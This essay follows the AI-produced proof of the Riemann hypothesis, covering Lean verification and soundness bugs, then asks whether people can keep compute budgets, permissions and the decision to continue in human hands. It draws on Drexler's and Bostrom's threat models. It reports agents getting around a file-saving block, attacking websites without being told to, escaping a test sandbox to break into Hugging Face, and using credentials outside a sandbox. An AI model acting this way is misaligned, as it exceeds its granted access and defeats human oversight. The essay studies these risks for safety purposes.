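Buzzard illustrates the first question with a version of Fermat's last theorem that looks right but is false because it covers all natural numbers. In Lean these include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still compiles the statement, though it can't be proved. Longer statements are harder to judge. A recent formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem, needs over 10,000 lines of definitions on top of Mathlib. Of the 290 OpenAI papers from October that came with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but the code could have verified the main result of only about 250 papers.

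People wrote a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis well before any proof existed. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes how it entered Mathlib as part of a larger project. The statement is one line long and matches the usual one, except that it explicitly excludes s = 1. The zeta function is infinite there, but Lean requires a function to have some value everywhere.

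Compiling a huge proof takes a powerful computer. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's last theorem, his own machine ran out of memory, and Anthropic lent him one with 96 processor cores. Andrew Sutherland at MIT reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that he compiled all 175,187 files of the Riemann proof on the day it came out. The Lean and Mathlib communities say that dozens of people have done the same.

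Code that compiles could still fail on the third question, for example by changing the definition of the zeta function or adding the conclusion as an axiom. To rule this out, the communities created a separate file with only Mathlib's statement, and two independent tools confirmed that the proof ends in exactly that statement. Sutherland also found that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms and that its copy of Mathlib matches the official one byte for byte.

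The fourth question had already come up in practice. In August, a bug in Lean's kernel, the program that does the final check on every proof, had let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem about whole numbers. Lean's developers released a fix an hour after the report. But the false disproof had also passed a week-old version of nanoda, the main outside checker, according to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576*. A month later, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, reported another bug in all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1. Alpöge's proof was built for version 4.33.1, so passing Lean's own check was not enough to establish that it was correct.

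The communities therefore ran several other checkers, written by different people in different programming languages. Two of these, con-leche and con-ron, come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, provided standard set theory is sound. Sutherland's run of con-leche processed 62 gigabytes of data in just over three minutes.

*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* announces a bet that, within a year, an AI-generated Lean proof of a significant result will pass Comparator, one of the two tools that matched the Riemann statement, and mislead experts for at least 48 hours. The Riemann proof is unlikely to be such a case, because its statement is short and a bug would have to affect several unrelated checkers. The risk seems greater for results like the classification of finite simple groups, a vast theorem about symmetry that the company Axiom recently formalized.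 Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked the hardest ones carefully.

### What a checked file can't show

Mathematicians can accept the theorem without trusting Claude, Alpöge or Anthropic. Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, but nobody has to rely on its reports. The proof is public, along with files or scripts from both of them, so anyone can repeat the checks without Claude Code.

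Because the checks don't depend on the proof's source, they also can't establish how it was produced. The same file would pass if Claude had written it in response to a single prompt, if a number theorist had dictated every lemma, or if a machine had broken into a thousand data centers to find it. The machine in Bostrom's story could also produce a valid proof. People need logs of the work and of the computers it ran on to find out who kept the work going and what else the system did while it ran.

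A Lean file can contain a correct proof and still be unsafe to compile, because Lean code is a program and compiling it can run other instructions. Buzzard compiled the Fermat proof in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because AI-generated code could in theory delete all his files. For a similar reason, the Lean and Mathlib communities ran their outside checkers on an inert export of the Riemann proof.

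### Two versions of the Navier–Stokes proof

Lean can accept the Lean version of a written proof even when the written proof is wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen give a simple example. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof of this, which factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for the same argument in Lean. The model instead returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it.

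They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One lemma in the written paper controls the first m derivatives of a function by using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean result needs m + 5, so the paper's lemma is stronger than what Lean has checked. The Lean version also proves a different inequality, by a different method, where the proof has to limit the effect of pressure far from the center.

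Neither mismatch casts doubt on the theorem. The Lean code still proves, using the weaker estimate, that a fluid can blow up under a smooth force. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that the written proof needs the same scrutiny as any other paper because Lean's check doesn't cover it, but they don't claim that the proof is wrong.

Such mismatches are likely whenever the only test is whether Lean accepts the result. The AI system revises its translation until the code compiles, whether that preserves the original argument, repairs it or replaces it. If the original is wrong, the code can compile only if the system changes the argument. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully, because resolving ambiguities can be harder than any problem a computer can solve. Their result doesn't prevent people from comparing a particular paper with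 its code, as the three of them did.

The Riemann proof avoids the problem because Alpöge released only the Lean version. He had said the written version was more than 250,000 pages long, but later called that number a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as about 60,000 pages. Mismatches could still appear in other people's explanations. For example, Rubinstein wrote his guide to the proof with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini, and Lean has not checked the guide's prose.

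### How digested is it?

Alpöge and his collaborators released three results on November 20, and Tao listed them in decreasing order of how "digested" they were.

| Result | Written explanation on November 20 |
|---|---|
| Euler equations can blow up without an outside force | A human-readable proof |
| Navier–Stokes equations can blow up without an outside force | A technically readable paper with a clear strategy, but not yet a proper write-up |
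| Generalized Riemann hypothesis | None beyond Alpöge's short letter |

All three have Lean proofs, so Tao ordered them by something that Lean doesn't measure. He expected the Riemann proof to take some time to digest, but said mathematicians at least had a human author to ask. Asking the author, Alpöge, helps less than usual because he has yet to master large parts of the argument himself. David Holmes, who helped write a declaration on AI and mathematics that thousands of mathematicians have signed, told Quanta Magazine that authorship traditionally combined many roles, including being able to answer questions about the work. Hexagon, a new site for mathematics papers, now requires contributors to disclose how much of a paper they understand.

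### The answer or the theory

Some mathematicians care most about whether a result is true. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, cares most that mathematics is consistent and reliable enough to support science and civilization. He formalized his own proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack equal spheres, to convince others that it was correct.

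The generalized Riemann hypothesis shows why just knowing that a statement is true can be valuable. For decades, mathematicians had proved theorems that assumed the hypothesis. One concerns a quick test for whether a number n is prime. The hypothesis implies that if n is not prime, the test will reveal this for at least one starting value up to 2(ln n)². For a number just above 10^24, trying about 6,100 starting values is therefore enough. Because of Alpöge's proof, this guarantee no longer depends on an unproved assumption, and nobody had to understand the proof to gain it.

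Other mathematicians value a famous problem mainly for what people learn by solving it. On September 3, days before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution, Tao warned that an AI-generated answer could spoil that problem as a source of further advances. Engineers and weather forecasters already know what their fluid simulations can and cannot do, so a proof would change little for them. But mathematicians had hoped that work on the problem would lead to the field's next advances. An answer without a usable method removes much of the incentive to do that work.

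The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede ask in *After Math* (2026) whether AI might leave mathematics "solved", as many people say it has left chess and Go. A chess player can win with a move that nobody can explain, and the next game still starts from the usual opening position. But mathematicians often start from the method of an earlier proof, as Alpöge did with Stepanov's. If they can't extract the method from a proof, they can use only its conclusion.

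The two views lead to different judgments of two of Anthropic's proofs. Buzzard said that we learn nothing about mathematics from Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's last theorem, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Number theorists already understood the argument, and the Lean version only made it more certain. For the Riemann hypothesis, the Lean code is the only complete record of a new argument, so mathematicians may have a lot to learn from it.

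It is uncertain how much there is to learn from the proof. Zador reports that as recently as October, Tao said on a podcast that the Riemann hypothesis was beyond current AI and that humans and AI together might make further progress around 2050. Zador also says that, so far, the proof appears to have needed no new kind of mathematics. If that is right, the code may not contain the theory that people expected from the proof, and somebody might still have to develop it, just as mathematicians still lack an elegant proof of the four color theorem. But the toy setting and the long chain of theta lifts are new ideas, and mathematicians may be able to build a theory around them.

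The Riemann hypothesis is resolved for someone who wants only the answer, and the 41 days in Alpöge's timeline are most of what that took. The work is unfinished for anyone who wants the theory, and it may need a long research program, though that program doesn't obviously need an AI system to run it. A model can rewrite or explain one part of the proof in a bounded run, while mathematicians decide which part they still don't understand. More agents would produce explanations faster, but some of the serial work would remain because people have to learn the ideas one after another.

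Lean can also help with this work. The Fields medalist Peter Scholze once asked others to verify one of his theorems because he still had small doubts about its proof. Johan Commelin's team used Lean as a guide to verify and simplify the argument without fully understanding it, according to a presentation by the developers of Lean (2026). However, the team had a written proof by a mathematician who could explain it. Readers of the Riemann proof have neither a full written version nor an author who knows all of it.

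### Simplifying the proof

The biggest reduction so far is the rewritten Lean proof of November 25, which Rubinstein has also checked. At 50 lines per page, its 76,000 lines would fill about 1,500 pages, compared with almost 350,000 for the original.

AI systems are much better suited to shortening a finished proof than to finding one. Lean can reject any change that breaks the proof, and a program can count the lines in each valid version and keep every small reduction. There is no such score for clarity. A shorter proof is often easier to understand, but making code more cryptic can also shorten it.

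People have made progress in explaining the proof by separating the hard part from the rest. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that Lean has checked the final steps separately, explicitly assuming the central bound on the error. Mathematicians can therefore study the bound without first working through everything that follows from it. Rubinstein's guide grew from 164 pages on November 21 to 265 the next day, and the newer version works through the simplest case of the construction in full.

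On December 2, Holtz shortened the argument that leads from the central bound to the Riemann hypothesis. Holtz's version only needs to control the average of a sum over primes at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on, rather than the sum at every point. There are only 31 fourth powers up to a million, but any zero to the right of the critical line would still be detectable from them. Holtz also restated the remaining estimate in a simpler form. After the first two weeks, readers understood much better why the bound implies the hypothesis, but they still had no written proof of the bound. According to Torres, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects it to take years to distill the ideas in the proof.

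## Can people keep the outer loop and the budget in their own hands?

In nearly every case so far, people chose the problem and supplied the computing, even when an AI system did all the mathematics. Under one proposal for using very capable systems safely, people must choose the problem, set the compute budget, read the result and decide whether to continue, while the AI works only within each run. A series of runs can still add up to a research program, because people may pass the findings of one run to the next, but the work stops if people don't start another run.

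People control the outer loop only if they actually decide whether to continue. Jarred Sumner's "keep going" messages in August gave Sumner that control only to the extent that Sumner might have sent something else. If a script always sends the message, or a program like AlphaEvolve makes the next call automatically, people control little more than the budget.

### Drexler's bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Drexler (2019) argues that people can get what they want from highly intelligent machines without giving any machine an open-ended goal. He pictures advanced AI as a large collection of services, such as translating, designing and proving theorems. The forum LessWrong defines an AI service as one that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time.

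Drexler's argument starts from Bostrom's own premises. Bostrom holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. People usually take this as a warning that a brilliant machine might have no goal except making paperclips, but Drexler points out that its goal might equally be to translate one sentence. Bostrom also argues that a wide range of goals would give a machine reasons to preserve itself and acquire resources. That range doesn't include every goal, and Drexler thinks practical tasks mostly fall outside it. A program translating one sentence has no use for a bigger computer next week because it will have finished by then, and more intelligence would improve the translation without making the task longer.

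For projects that look too broad for people to direct, such as curing cancer, Drexler proposes dividing the work so that no single system is given the whole goal. Some systems would model cells, others would run experiments or compare research proposals, and people would allocate the money and approve the trials.

A famous conjecture is harder to classify under this scheme. The result is bounded, since a proof is a finite file, but nobody knows beforehand how much work it will take. "Prove the Riemann hypothesis" is therefore an open-ended task. Setting a budget makes it bounded, as in "work on the Riemann hypothesis for 100 hours and report what you have."

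Drexler also expected development to keep systems narrow, because computing costs money and developers would remove abilities that a task didn't need. This has not happened with the models of 2026. The unit distance result came from a general-purpose model, and models that prove theorems also write software and run other agents. Drexler mentioned theorem provers as systems that are not agents in any conventional sense, but Claude's agent E2 diagnosed a slow computer and got around a block on saving files while it worked on a theorem. Since the models are not narrow, people have to impose limits when they set up each run.

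### Setting the limits

A limit on tokens restricts how much a system can write in total, but not how fast. At 100 tokens a second, one agent would take about 39 hours to write the 14 million tokens that Claude used to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but 100 agents could write them in 23 minutes. A limit on time doesn't restrict the total, because 10,000 agents can write 3.6 billion tokens in an hour. A limit on money also covers other expenses, such as rented machines. Someone who wants to know in advance how large a run can get needs all three limits.

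Any such limit will end some runs shortly before they would have succeeded. A two-hour limit would have stopped E2 about 19 minutes before it wrote out its argument.

People must also decide what a system may carry from one run to the next. If it carries nothing, it can't build up a plan over several weeks, and a mistake in one run can't mislead the next. Drexler notes that digital systems make this easy to control, because their memory is separate from the part that does the task. But a system without notes will repeat its failures and can't build on them. E2 could start from the obstacle an earlier agent had found, but only because that agent's report was still on the machine. A compromise is to carry over a short report that a person has read. This loses whatever the report leaves out, which may include an important half-formed idea.

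Network and tool access determines what a system can affect outside the problem. Drexler argues that, in general, a system cannot perform a task that depends on information it lacks, or pass on information it never had. In his example of broad access, a system can read and write anywhere on the internet and aims to move as much money as possible into certain accounts. It might bet on a company's shares falling and then manipulate the news or crash a power grid.

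An agent needs much less access for mathematics than for most work, and can get far with a library of papers, a programming language and Lean. OpenAI gave its Navier–Stokes agents a stored copy of the internet, which they could read without being able to send anything out. But a stored copy goes out of date. If Alpöge and Claude had been working from one made on October 5, they would have missed the argument OpenAI published the next day, which started them toward their proof.

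Letting agents launch more agents can undo every other limit. Suppose each agent may use a million tokens and launch two more agents on the same terms. After ten rounds of launches there are 2,047 agents, with a combined allowance of about two billion tokens. The cap therefore has to apply to the first agent and all its descendants combined. If new agents have to share the allowance of the agent that launched them, the total stays at one million however many there are.

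People could instead approve every launch. In August, Claude's coordinator and its sub-agents launched 64 agents in 54 hours, about one every 50 minutes, day and night. No single person could have approved them all promptly. When an infrastructure error stopped the agent that had just found the key inequality, the coordinator restarted it within seven minutes. If a sleeping mathematician had to approve the restart, the work would have waited until morning, though no files would have been lost.

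Finally, something has to end the run, whether Lean accepting a proof, a cap, a scheduled review, or an alarm, for instance when an agent tries to reach a machine it has no reason to use. A run that stops unless someone renews it stays limited even if people forget about it, while one that continues until someone objects depends on their attention. Stopping when the system reports failure would save a lot of computing, but it would have been a mistake with E2, which found its result an hour and a half after it started writing up why its plan could not work.

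### Twenty runs or one

Some illustrative numbers make it easier to judge how much time human review adds. Suppose a project needs 200 hours of an agent's work. The agent could work without a break, or people could divide the work into 20 runs of ten hours each. In the second case, a mathematician does one review a day, spending two hours reading a run's report before approving the next run. Every run after the first also loses an hour to rereading notes and redoing work that the notes left out.

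An agent that writes 100 tokens a second costs $18 an hour at $50 per million tokens, while the mathematician's time costs $100 an hour. When 100 agents work in parallel, the mathematician still reads one joint report per run.

| | One unbroken run | 20 reviewed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Working time per agent | 200 hours | 219 hours |
| Reviewer's time before the final result | None | 38 hours |
| Time from start to finish | 8 days | 20 days |
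| Longest run without a review | 200 hours | 11 hours |
| Cost with one agent | $3,600 | $7,700 |
| Cost with 100 agents | $360,000 | $398,000 |

Review more than doubles the cost of a project with one agent, mostly because of the mathematician's time, but adds only about 11% with 100 agents, and nearly all of that pays for repeated work. Large projects can therefore easily afford a reviewer, but they have more to gain from good notes. If each restart took five hours instead of one, the reviewed version would need 95 extra hours, almost 50% more. And if an idea takes 15 uninterrupted hours to develop, ten-hour runs may never produce it unless the unfinished version is recorded in the notes.

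Reviews can also limit wasted effort. If the agent takes a wrong turn after 60 hours and never notices, an unbroken run wastes the remaining 140, whereas a reviewer might catch the mistake within a day. But a reviewer can also wrongly abandon a good approach. If the chance of that is only 2% at each review, the chance of it happening at least once in 19 reviews is 32%. For a deep problem, this could easily be the biggest drawback of reviews, especially if Thomas Bloom is right that AI gets its most surprising results by persevering where a person would give up. Reviewers could reduce the risk by stopping runs only for budget or safety reasons, and not because the mathematics looks unpromising.

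### Ten paperclips

The proposal assumes that a limited task gives a machine no reason to seek more resources. In a conversation that Drexler dates to about 1990, Minsky doubted this even for a machine that only had to play the best possible chess.

Bostrom extends the worry to goals that a machine can finish. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary, gives an example from his book in which a machine's only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it has apparently made them, it can still become more certain that there are ten, because it may have miscounted or its memory may be false. Stopping gains it nothing, so it keeps checking and building better equipment to check with.

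The same reasoning applies to a proof. Suppose a machine values a correct proof at 1 and anything else at 0. Its first proof has a 1% chance of containing an error, and each check halves that chance. The first check is worth 0.005 and the tenth about 0.00001. The gains shrink but never reach zero, so the machine never stops checking.

One reply is to penalize the machine for the resources it uses. If each check carries a penalty of 0.0001 on the same scale, the sixth check is worth making because it gains about 0.00016, but the seventh is not because it gains only about 0.00008. Drexler favors objectives like this, which penalize resource use and side effects. The penalties have to cover everything that matters, since a machine penalized for using its own computing but not other people's has a reason to use other people's. They also work only if the machine ends up with the goal its developers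 wrote, and Soares expects training to produce a different one.

A deadline in an AI system's goal helps less than it seems to. If the system's only goal is to produce the best proof it can by Friday, it has no use for computing power next month, but it can still use more before Friday.

Enforcing the limit from outside is more robust. An ordinary program counts the tokens and ends the run at the cap, whatever the machine's goal is. Bostrom's machine would still have a reason to continue, but the program would stop it. Likewise, the machine doesn't have to decide when a proof has passed enough checks. People made that decision for the Riemann hypothesis when they chose which independent checkers to run.

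This reply depends on the machine being unable to reach the counter, the account that pays for the computing, or a person it could talk into raising the cap. A machine like Bostrom's would try to get around an outside limit as it would any other obstacle. His argument doesn't defeat the proposal, but it explains why a cap does little to restrain a system with broad access to the machines that enforce it.

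There is some evidence that current systems do not behave like the paperclip machine. In August, Claude's coordinator concluded that more checking by copies of itself would add little and asked for a human reader. One session with one model can't show what a more capable system would do, but it does show that a system can do original mathematics without endlessly seeking more certainty.

### When the answer is a program

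*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, a 2022 post on LessWrong, tells a story about a careful user whose language model has no memory, no goals of its own, and no ability to think ahead for more than the equivalent of about ten seconds. The user asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model replies with a short script that would prompt the model for a list of ideas, prompt it again for code to carry out each idea, and run all the code.

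The model can produce this script without wanting anything, because its training made it good at answering questions, and a loop that repeatedly calls a capable model is a good answer to many of them. In the story, the user reads the script and decides not to run it. If the user had run it, the script might have crashed or placed a dozen unwanted orders. In the worst case, the programs it generated would have improved one another and spread to other computers in the local cluster, using a login command saved on the machine. Forbidding the model to call itself wouldn't help, because it could recommend calling a different model.

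*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* concludes that the danger comes from being extremely good at general tasks, and that agents are merely the most convenient way for this ability to do harm. One reader objected in a comment that this treats agency and the power to optimize as independent, which the reader considered false on any reasonable definition of the two. If the reader is right, taking agency away from a system also takes away some of its ability. Limits on agency would then prevent more mathematical progress, but they would also remove more of the danger.

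A run on an open problem can end with a proof or with advice about what to do next. A proof is fairly safe to accept, since Lean can check it and mathematicians can cite it without carrying out instructions from the machine. The advice might be to launch 5,000 copies of the model with certain prompts and have them exchange notes, which is the mathematical equivalent of the paperclip script. It would also be quite reasonable advice, because OpenAI did something similar in September and it worked. Someone who follows it may hand over the outer loop without noticing, because it seems to them that they only accepted an answer.

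For this reason, people have to check both whether the model is an agent and what process its answer would start, and they have to give that process its own budget. The script in the story became dangerous only because it could make unlimited calls and log in to other machines. The limits described above would have contained it, because with 100 calls and no network, it would have tried some ideas and stopped.

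Some answers are dangerous even if no program ever runs. In the post's later examples, the model helps invent self-replicating machines, or improves computers so much that somebody else builds a dangerous AI. Pure mathematics has fewer answers like this. One example is a fast method for factoring large numbers, which would break much of the encryption that protects the internet. A compute budget restricts how a system finds such a method but doesn't affect what people do with it.

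### Approving without understanding

A person who reads every report may still not understand the research. Alpöge, a number theorist, fell behind Claude near the end of the Riemann proof, and most reviewers would fall behind much sooner. If they approve each run because the last one seemed to go well, the AI system is effectively setting the direction.

Other models can help with the reading. *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (Idrissi, 2026) describes one mathematician's routine of giving a promising argument to two or three other models, asking them what is wrong with it, and then reading it critically. The models' objections often save time, but Idrissi doesn't treat their agreement as conclusive, because their errors are not independent. Suppose three models each miss 10% of serious errors. If their misses were independent, all three would miss only one error in 1,000. But if half of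 each model's misses came from a blind spot that all three share, all three would miss at least one in 20.

Drexler suggests using critics that differ in their abilities and information and that remember nothing from one problem to the next. This is meant to make it hard for them to cooperate in deceiving people, since a single honest critic could expose the others. The approach helps more against deliberate deception than against blind spots that models share because they learned from much the same text.

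Reports can also mislead by being persuasive. Nearly every report on an unfinished proof has to recommend either stopping or continuing, and if developers trained a system to get its runs renewed, it would learn to make its work sound promising. Drexler recommends judging advice by its results when people follow it, not by whether they follow it. A system trained that way would get no reward for merely persuading the reviewer to grant another 50 hours.

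How much a reviewer has to understand also depends on the decision being made. In research on AI itself, Drexler writes, a person can participate in the work, guide it by setting goals and judging results, or monitor it by watching things like information flow and resource use. Participation can slow the work down, but guidance and monitoring can happen alongside the work.

In mathematics, this divides the outer loop into a part that is easy for people to control and a part that is hard. People can keep control of the budget and the permissions even when they can't follow the mathematics. A university's accounts office can refuse to pay for another month of computing, and an engineer can see from the logs that an agent tried to connect to an outside machine. Choosing the next approach does require understanding the mathematics, so people are likely to lose control of that first. That loss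 matters less for the catastrophe story, because a machine that chooses its own lemmas on a fixed budget still can't take over a power station.

### Longer runs win races

A laboratory that stops every evening for review will sometimes lose to one that doesn't. The difference between eight and 20 days in the example above would have mattered in September, when OpenAI raced to a proof within days of hearing a rumor that somebody else had one.

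Drexler expects competition to do less damage than this suggests. Competition pushes people to hand over decisions that must be made quickly, as in missile defense or financial trading. Strategic decisions are less urgent and have higher stakes. A system that could make excellent strategic decisions could also offer people excellent options, so they would gain little by letting it choose. The Navier–Stokes effort fits this well, since OpenAI's researchers kept most of the strategic decisions and left the mathematics to the agents.

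But the line between the two kinds of decision can move without anyone intending to give up control. A laboratory whose ten-hour runs go well may try 100 hours, and then a month. People would still approve every run, but only 12 times a year, and each run would include hundreds of choices that people used to review. Drexler's argument explains why leaders would want to keep the final say, but not how often they would use it.

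Laboratories could recover most of the lost time by reviewing one run while the next is under way. In the example, the 20 runs would then take about nine days instead of 20, provided the mathematician could review two or three reports a day. However, the system might work for most of a day on something the reviewer is about to reject. A cap on each run would limit the wasted computing to a known amount, which a well-funded laboratory would probably accept.

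### What laboratories publish

Outsiders can judge who held the outer loop only from what laboratories disclose. In September, mathematicians set out what they wanted to know. OpenAI had approached some of them about an external advisory board, and they decided, with its agreement, to form an independent group instead. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) is based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Its nine members, including Timothy Gowers, Edward Witten and Ravi Vakil, accept no payment for the work and have no power over any company's decisions. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, writes that, apart from confidentiality requirements, they have signed nothing that restricts their public statements.

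The group's immediate task was to advise OpenAI on how to release a large number of results. *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, OpenAI's announcement of September 21, reports that the company's internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. The group asked mathematicians for their views and received more than 600 replies.

AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), published on September 29, recommends that laboratories disclose the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost for each result, and explain how they came to use AI on that problem. A laboratory that releases many results at once should also say how it chose the problems and how many others of similar difficulty its models failed to solve. The group's main concern was that people should be able to understand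 and credit the mathematics, but the same details would reveal a good deal about the outer loop.

OpenAI released its October results a week later and said it had drawn on this advice. It gave the number of problems attempted, which Willison (2026) had found missing in August. It followed the other recommendations only partly. The ten prompts and ten summaries of reasoning covered a small part of the release's 372 families of related results, and OpenAI gave an average for the computing instead of a figure for each result. The group wanted a repository that no AI laboratory controlled, but OpenAI used its own and said it was still looking at alternatives.

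AGMAI and OpenAI also disagree about whether laboratories should test advanced problems on models that other scientists cannot use. AGMAI asked laboratories to stop in its first recommendation. OpenAI replied, in effect, that it would continue because evaluating its internal models on mathematics helps it develop tools for researchers.

Disclosure varies a great deal from one result to another, even within the same company.

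| Result | Computing used | Number of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Two thirds of the zeros (Anthropic, August) | 31 million output tokens | About 60 |
| Navier–Stokes (OpenAI, September) | 130 billion output tokens | About 10,000 |
| October release (OpenAI) | About 3 hours of ChatGPT Pro on average | One for most results |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis (Anthropic, October) | 14 million output tokens | Not disclosed |
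| Riemann hypothesis (Anthropic, November) | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Exotic sphere (OpenAI, December) | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

Outsiders know the least about how much computing the two most recent results took, though these are among the most famous. Every figure in the table is an amount the system used. For a budget as a safeguard, the most important number is the limit set beforehand, and even in the better-documented cases, neither company has published one or named who could have raised it. AGMAI asks for time and cost, but laboratories measure these afterward and could publish both even if they had let a system run with no limit.

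## Does more autonomy bring back the conditions of the catastrophe story?

The Riemann catastrophe requires an AI with an unbounded goal, the ability to plan actions in the outside world, access to more resources, and no effective way to stop it. The mathematics systems of 2026 mostly did not meet these conditions. An agent that ran a research program for months and managed its own computing would come closer, but autonomy alone would not meet all four.

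| Condition | Mathematics systems of 2026 | One agent running a months-long program with its own compute |
|---|---|---|
| Unbounded goal | Partly: some prompts set no limit, but the systems did not act as if they had none | More likely, because the goal has to survive every setback |
| Planning over the outside world | Barely: agents planned proofs and dealt with their own machines | Yes, if the agent has to buy or negotiate for computing |
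| Access to more resources | No known case: agents divided up what people supplied | Only if the agent can exceed its allowance |
| No effective stop | No: people ended or redirected the work | Not by itself, but people would find it harder to know when to stop the work |

### An unbounded goal

An instruction that sets no limit on resources does not necessarily lead an AI to seek unlimited resources. Jarred Sumner set no limit when he asked Claude to make a serious attempt at the Riemann hypothesis, and the wording of his request was nearly the same as the instruction in Bostrom's story. But Claude had to be pressed to start its second session, and it ended its checks by asking for a human reader. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents likewise stopped when they met the official conditions, although a stronger theorem was possible.

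A months-long program would need a system that gives up less easily. In August, Claude got its best result only after Sumner asked for new ideas, so a developer who wanted more theorems would have good reason to train the next model to keep going unprompted. Soares's argument is about systems like that. Training for persistence could lead a model to pursue a goal without limit just because its instructions didn't mention one.

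Giving the system a small task does not guarantee that it will use limited means. The New York Times reported in September that OpenAI's agents had attacked government and university websites in at least four incidents without being told to. In the May case, people had asked only for simple data retrieval, according to Slashdot's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026), which carried the report. That task has an obvious end, and the agent could have reported that the data was unavailable.

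### Planning over the outside world

The agents that worked on famous theorems made plans mostly about lemmas, programs and one another. Claude's coordinator made no network requests, and OpenAI's agents read a stored copy of the internet. Their plans involved the outside world only in details like E2's slow calculations and the blocked file.

This was due to the setup, not to any inability of the models. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July an agent running on OpenAI's models escaped a test environment during a cybersecurity benchmark and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agent's goal was a score on a test, which is about as confined as the goal of proving a theorem. The chess program in the earlier objection to Soares could not have done anything similar.

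An agent that manages a large amount of computing would have to do some planning of this kind. Suppose it has $1 million to spend over six months on a theorem in number theory. It can rent guaranteed machines at $4 an hour, which gives it 250,000 hours, or pay $2 an hour for machines that their owner may take back at any time. If interruptions waste 30% of the cheaper time, it still gets 350,000 useful hours. To choose well, the agent has to predict how people and markets will behave, including what the owner will do, whether prices will fall, and perhaps whether asking would get it a discount.

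A developer could avoid most of this by having the agent request computing hours from an ordinary scheduling program. The agent would still decide which approaches to use them on, which is what matters for the mathematics, but it could not bargain with suppliers.

### Access to more resources

In every well-documented case, people supplied the hardware. No published account describes an agent obtaining more for a proof, but without published limits on the hardware available to agents, outsiders cannot tell whether one could have done so.

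Anthropic tested how often its models used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox. Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting* (2026). However, the newer model also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its behavior outside tests harder to predict.

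Even a low rate matters more in a long program, because the agent has more opportunities. If an agent had 20 independent opportunities like those in the test and a 3.1% chance of taking each, it would have a 47% chance of taking at least one. The real figure could be much lower, because Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox, and an agent that declines one opportunity will probably decline similar ones. But a test of separate scenarios doesn't measure what happens over six months.

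Using a stray password is also far short of taking over a planet's computers. To match the Navier–Stokes effort's 130 billion output tokens in 30 days, an agent would need about 500 copies of itself running nonstop at 100 tokens a second each. Ordinary rented computers would not be enough, because the copies would need the model itself, and an unreleased model is normally kept on the developer's own systems. An agent trying to do more mathematics would therefore gain most from its developer's machines and accounts, so those are the most important to secure.

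### No effective stop

People could stop the mathematical work of 2026. OpenAI cut short its attempts on five Millennium problems because another problem looked more promising. In September, it took the much more drastic step of pausing the training of its latest models, hours after disclosing that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer involving its agents. Slashdot's *After Dozens of Incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, OpenAI Pauses Model Training* (2026) carries the Associated Press report. Pessimists might not have expected a company in a race to give up training time.

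But someone has to notice a problem before they can stop it. The agent that broke into Hugging Face had been loose for a week before OpenAI noticed, according to a Reuters report that Moon (2026) summarizes in *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days*. In a week, a single agent writing 100 tokens a second produces about 60 million tokens, which is enough for a lot of planning and roughly twice what Claude used in its two August sessions on the Riemann hypothesis combined.

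A program that runs for months would be harder to stop, for ordinary reasons. Developers would want every part of it to recover from crashes, as Claude's did in August, but then ending one process would no longer end the work. To stop it, they would have to cut off all the agents and their accounts together. People might also hesitate to do that, because an unexplained network request is easier to excuse after five months and several million dollars than on the first day.

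An agent could pursue a theorem for a year and still be unable to exceed its allowance or access the program that enforces it. Such an agent would meet the conditions about goals and perhaps planning, but not the other two.

### How near is a months-long program?

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks models can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task it is expected to complete half the time, measured by how long a human expert needs. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours. On METR's tasks, which largely involve software, the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

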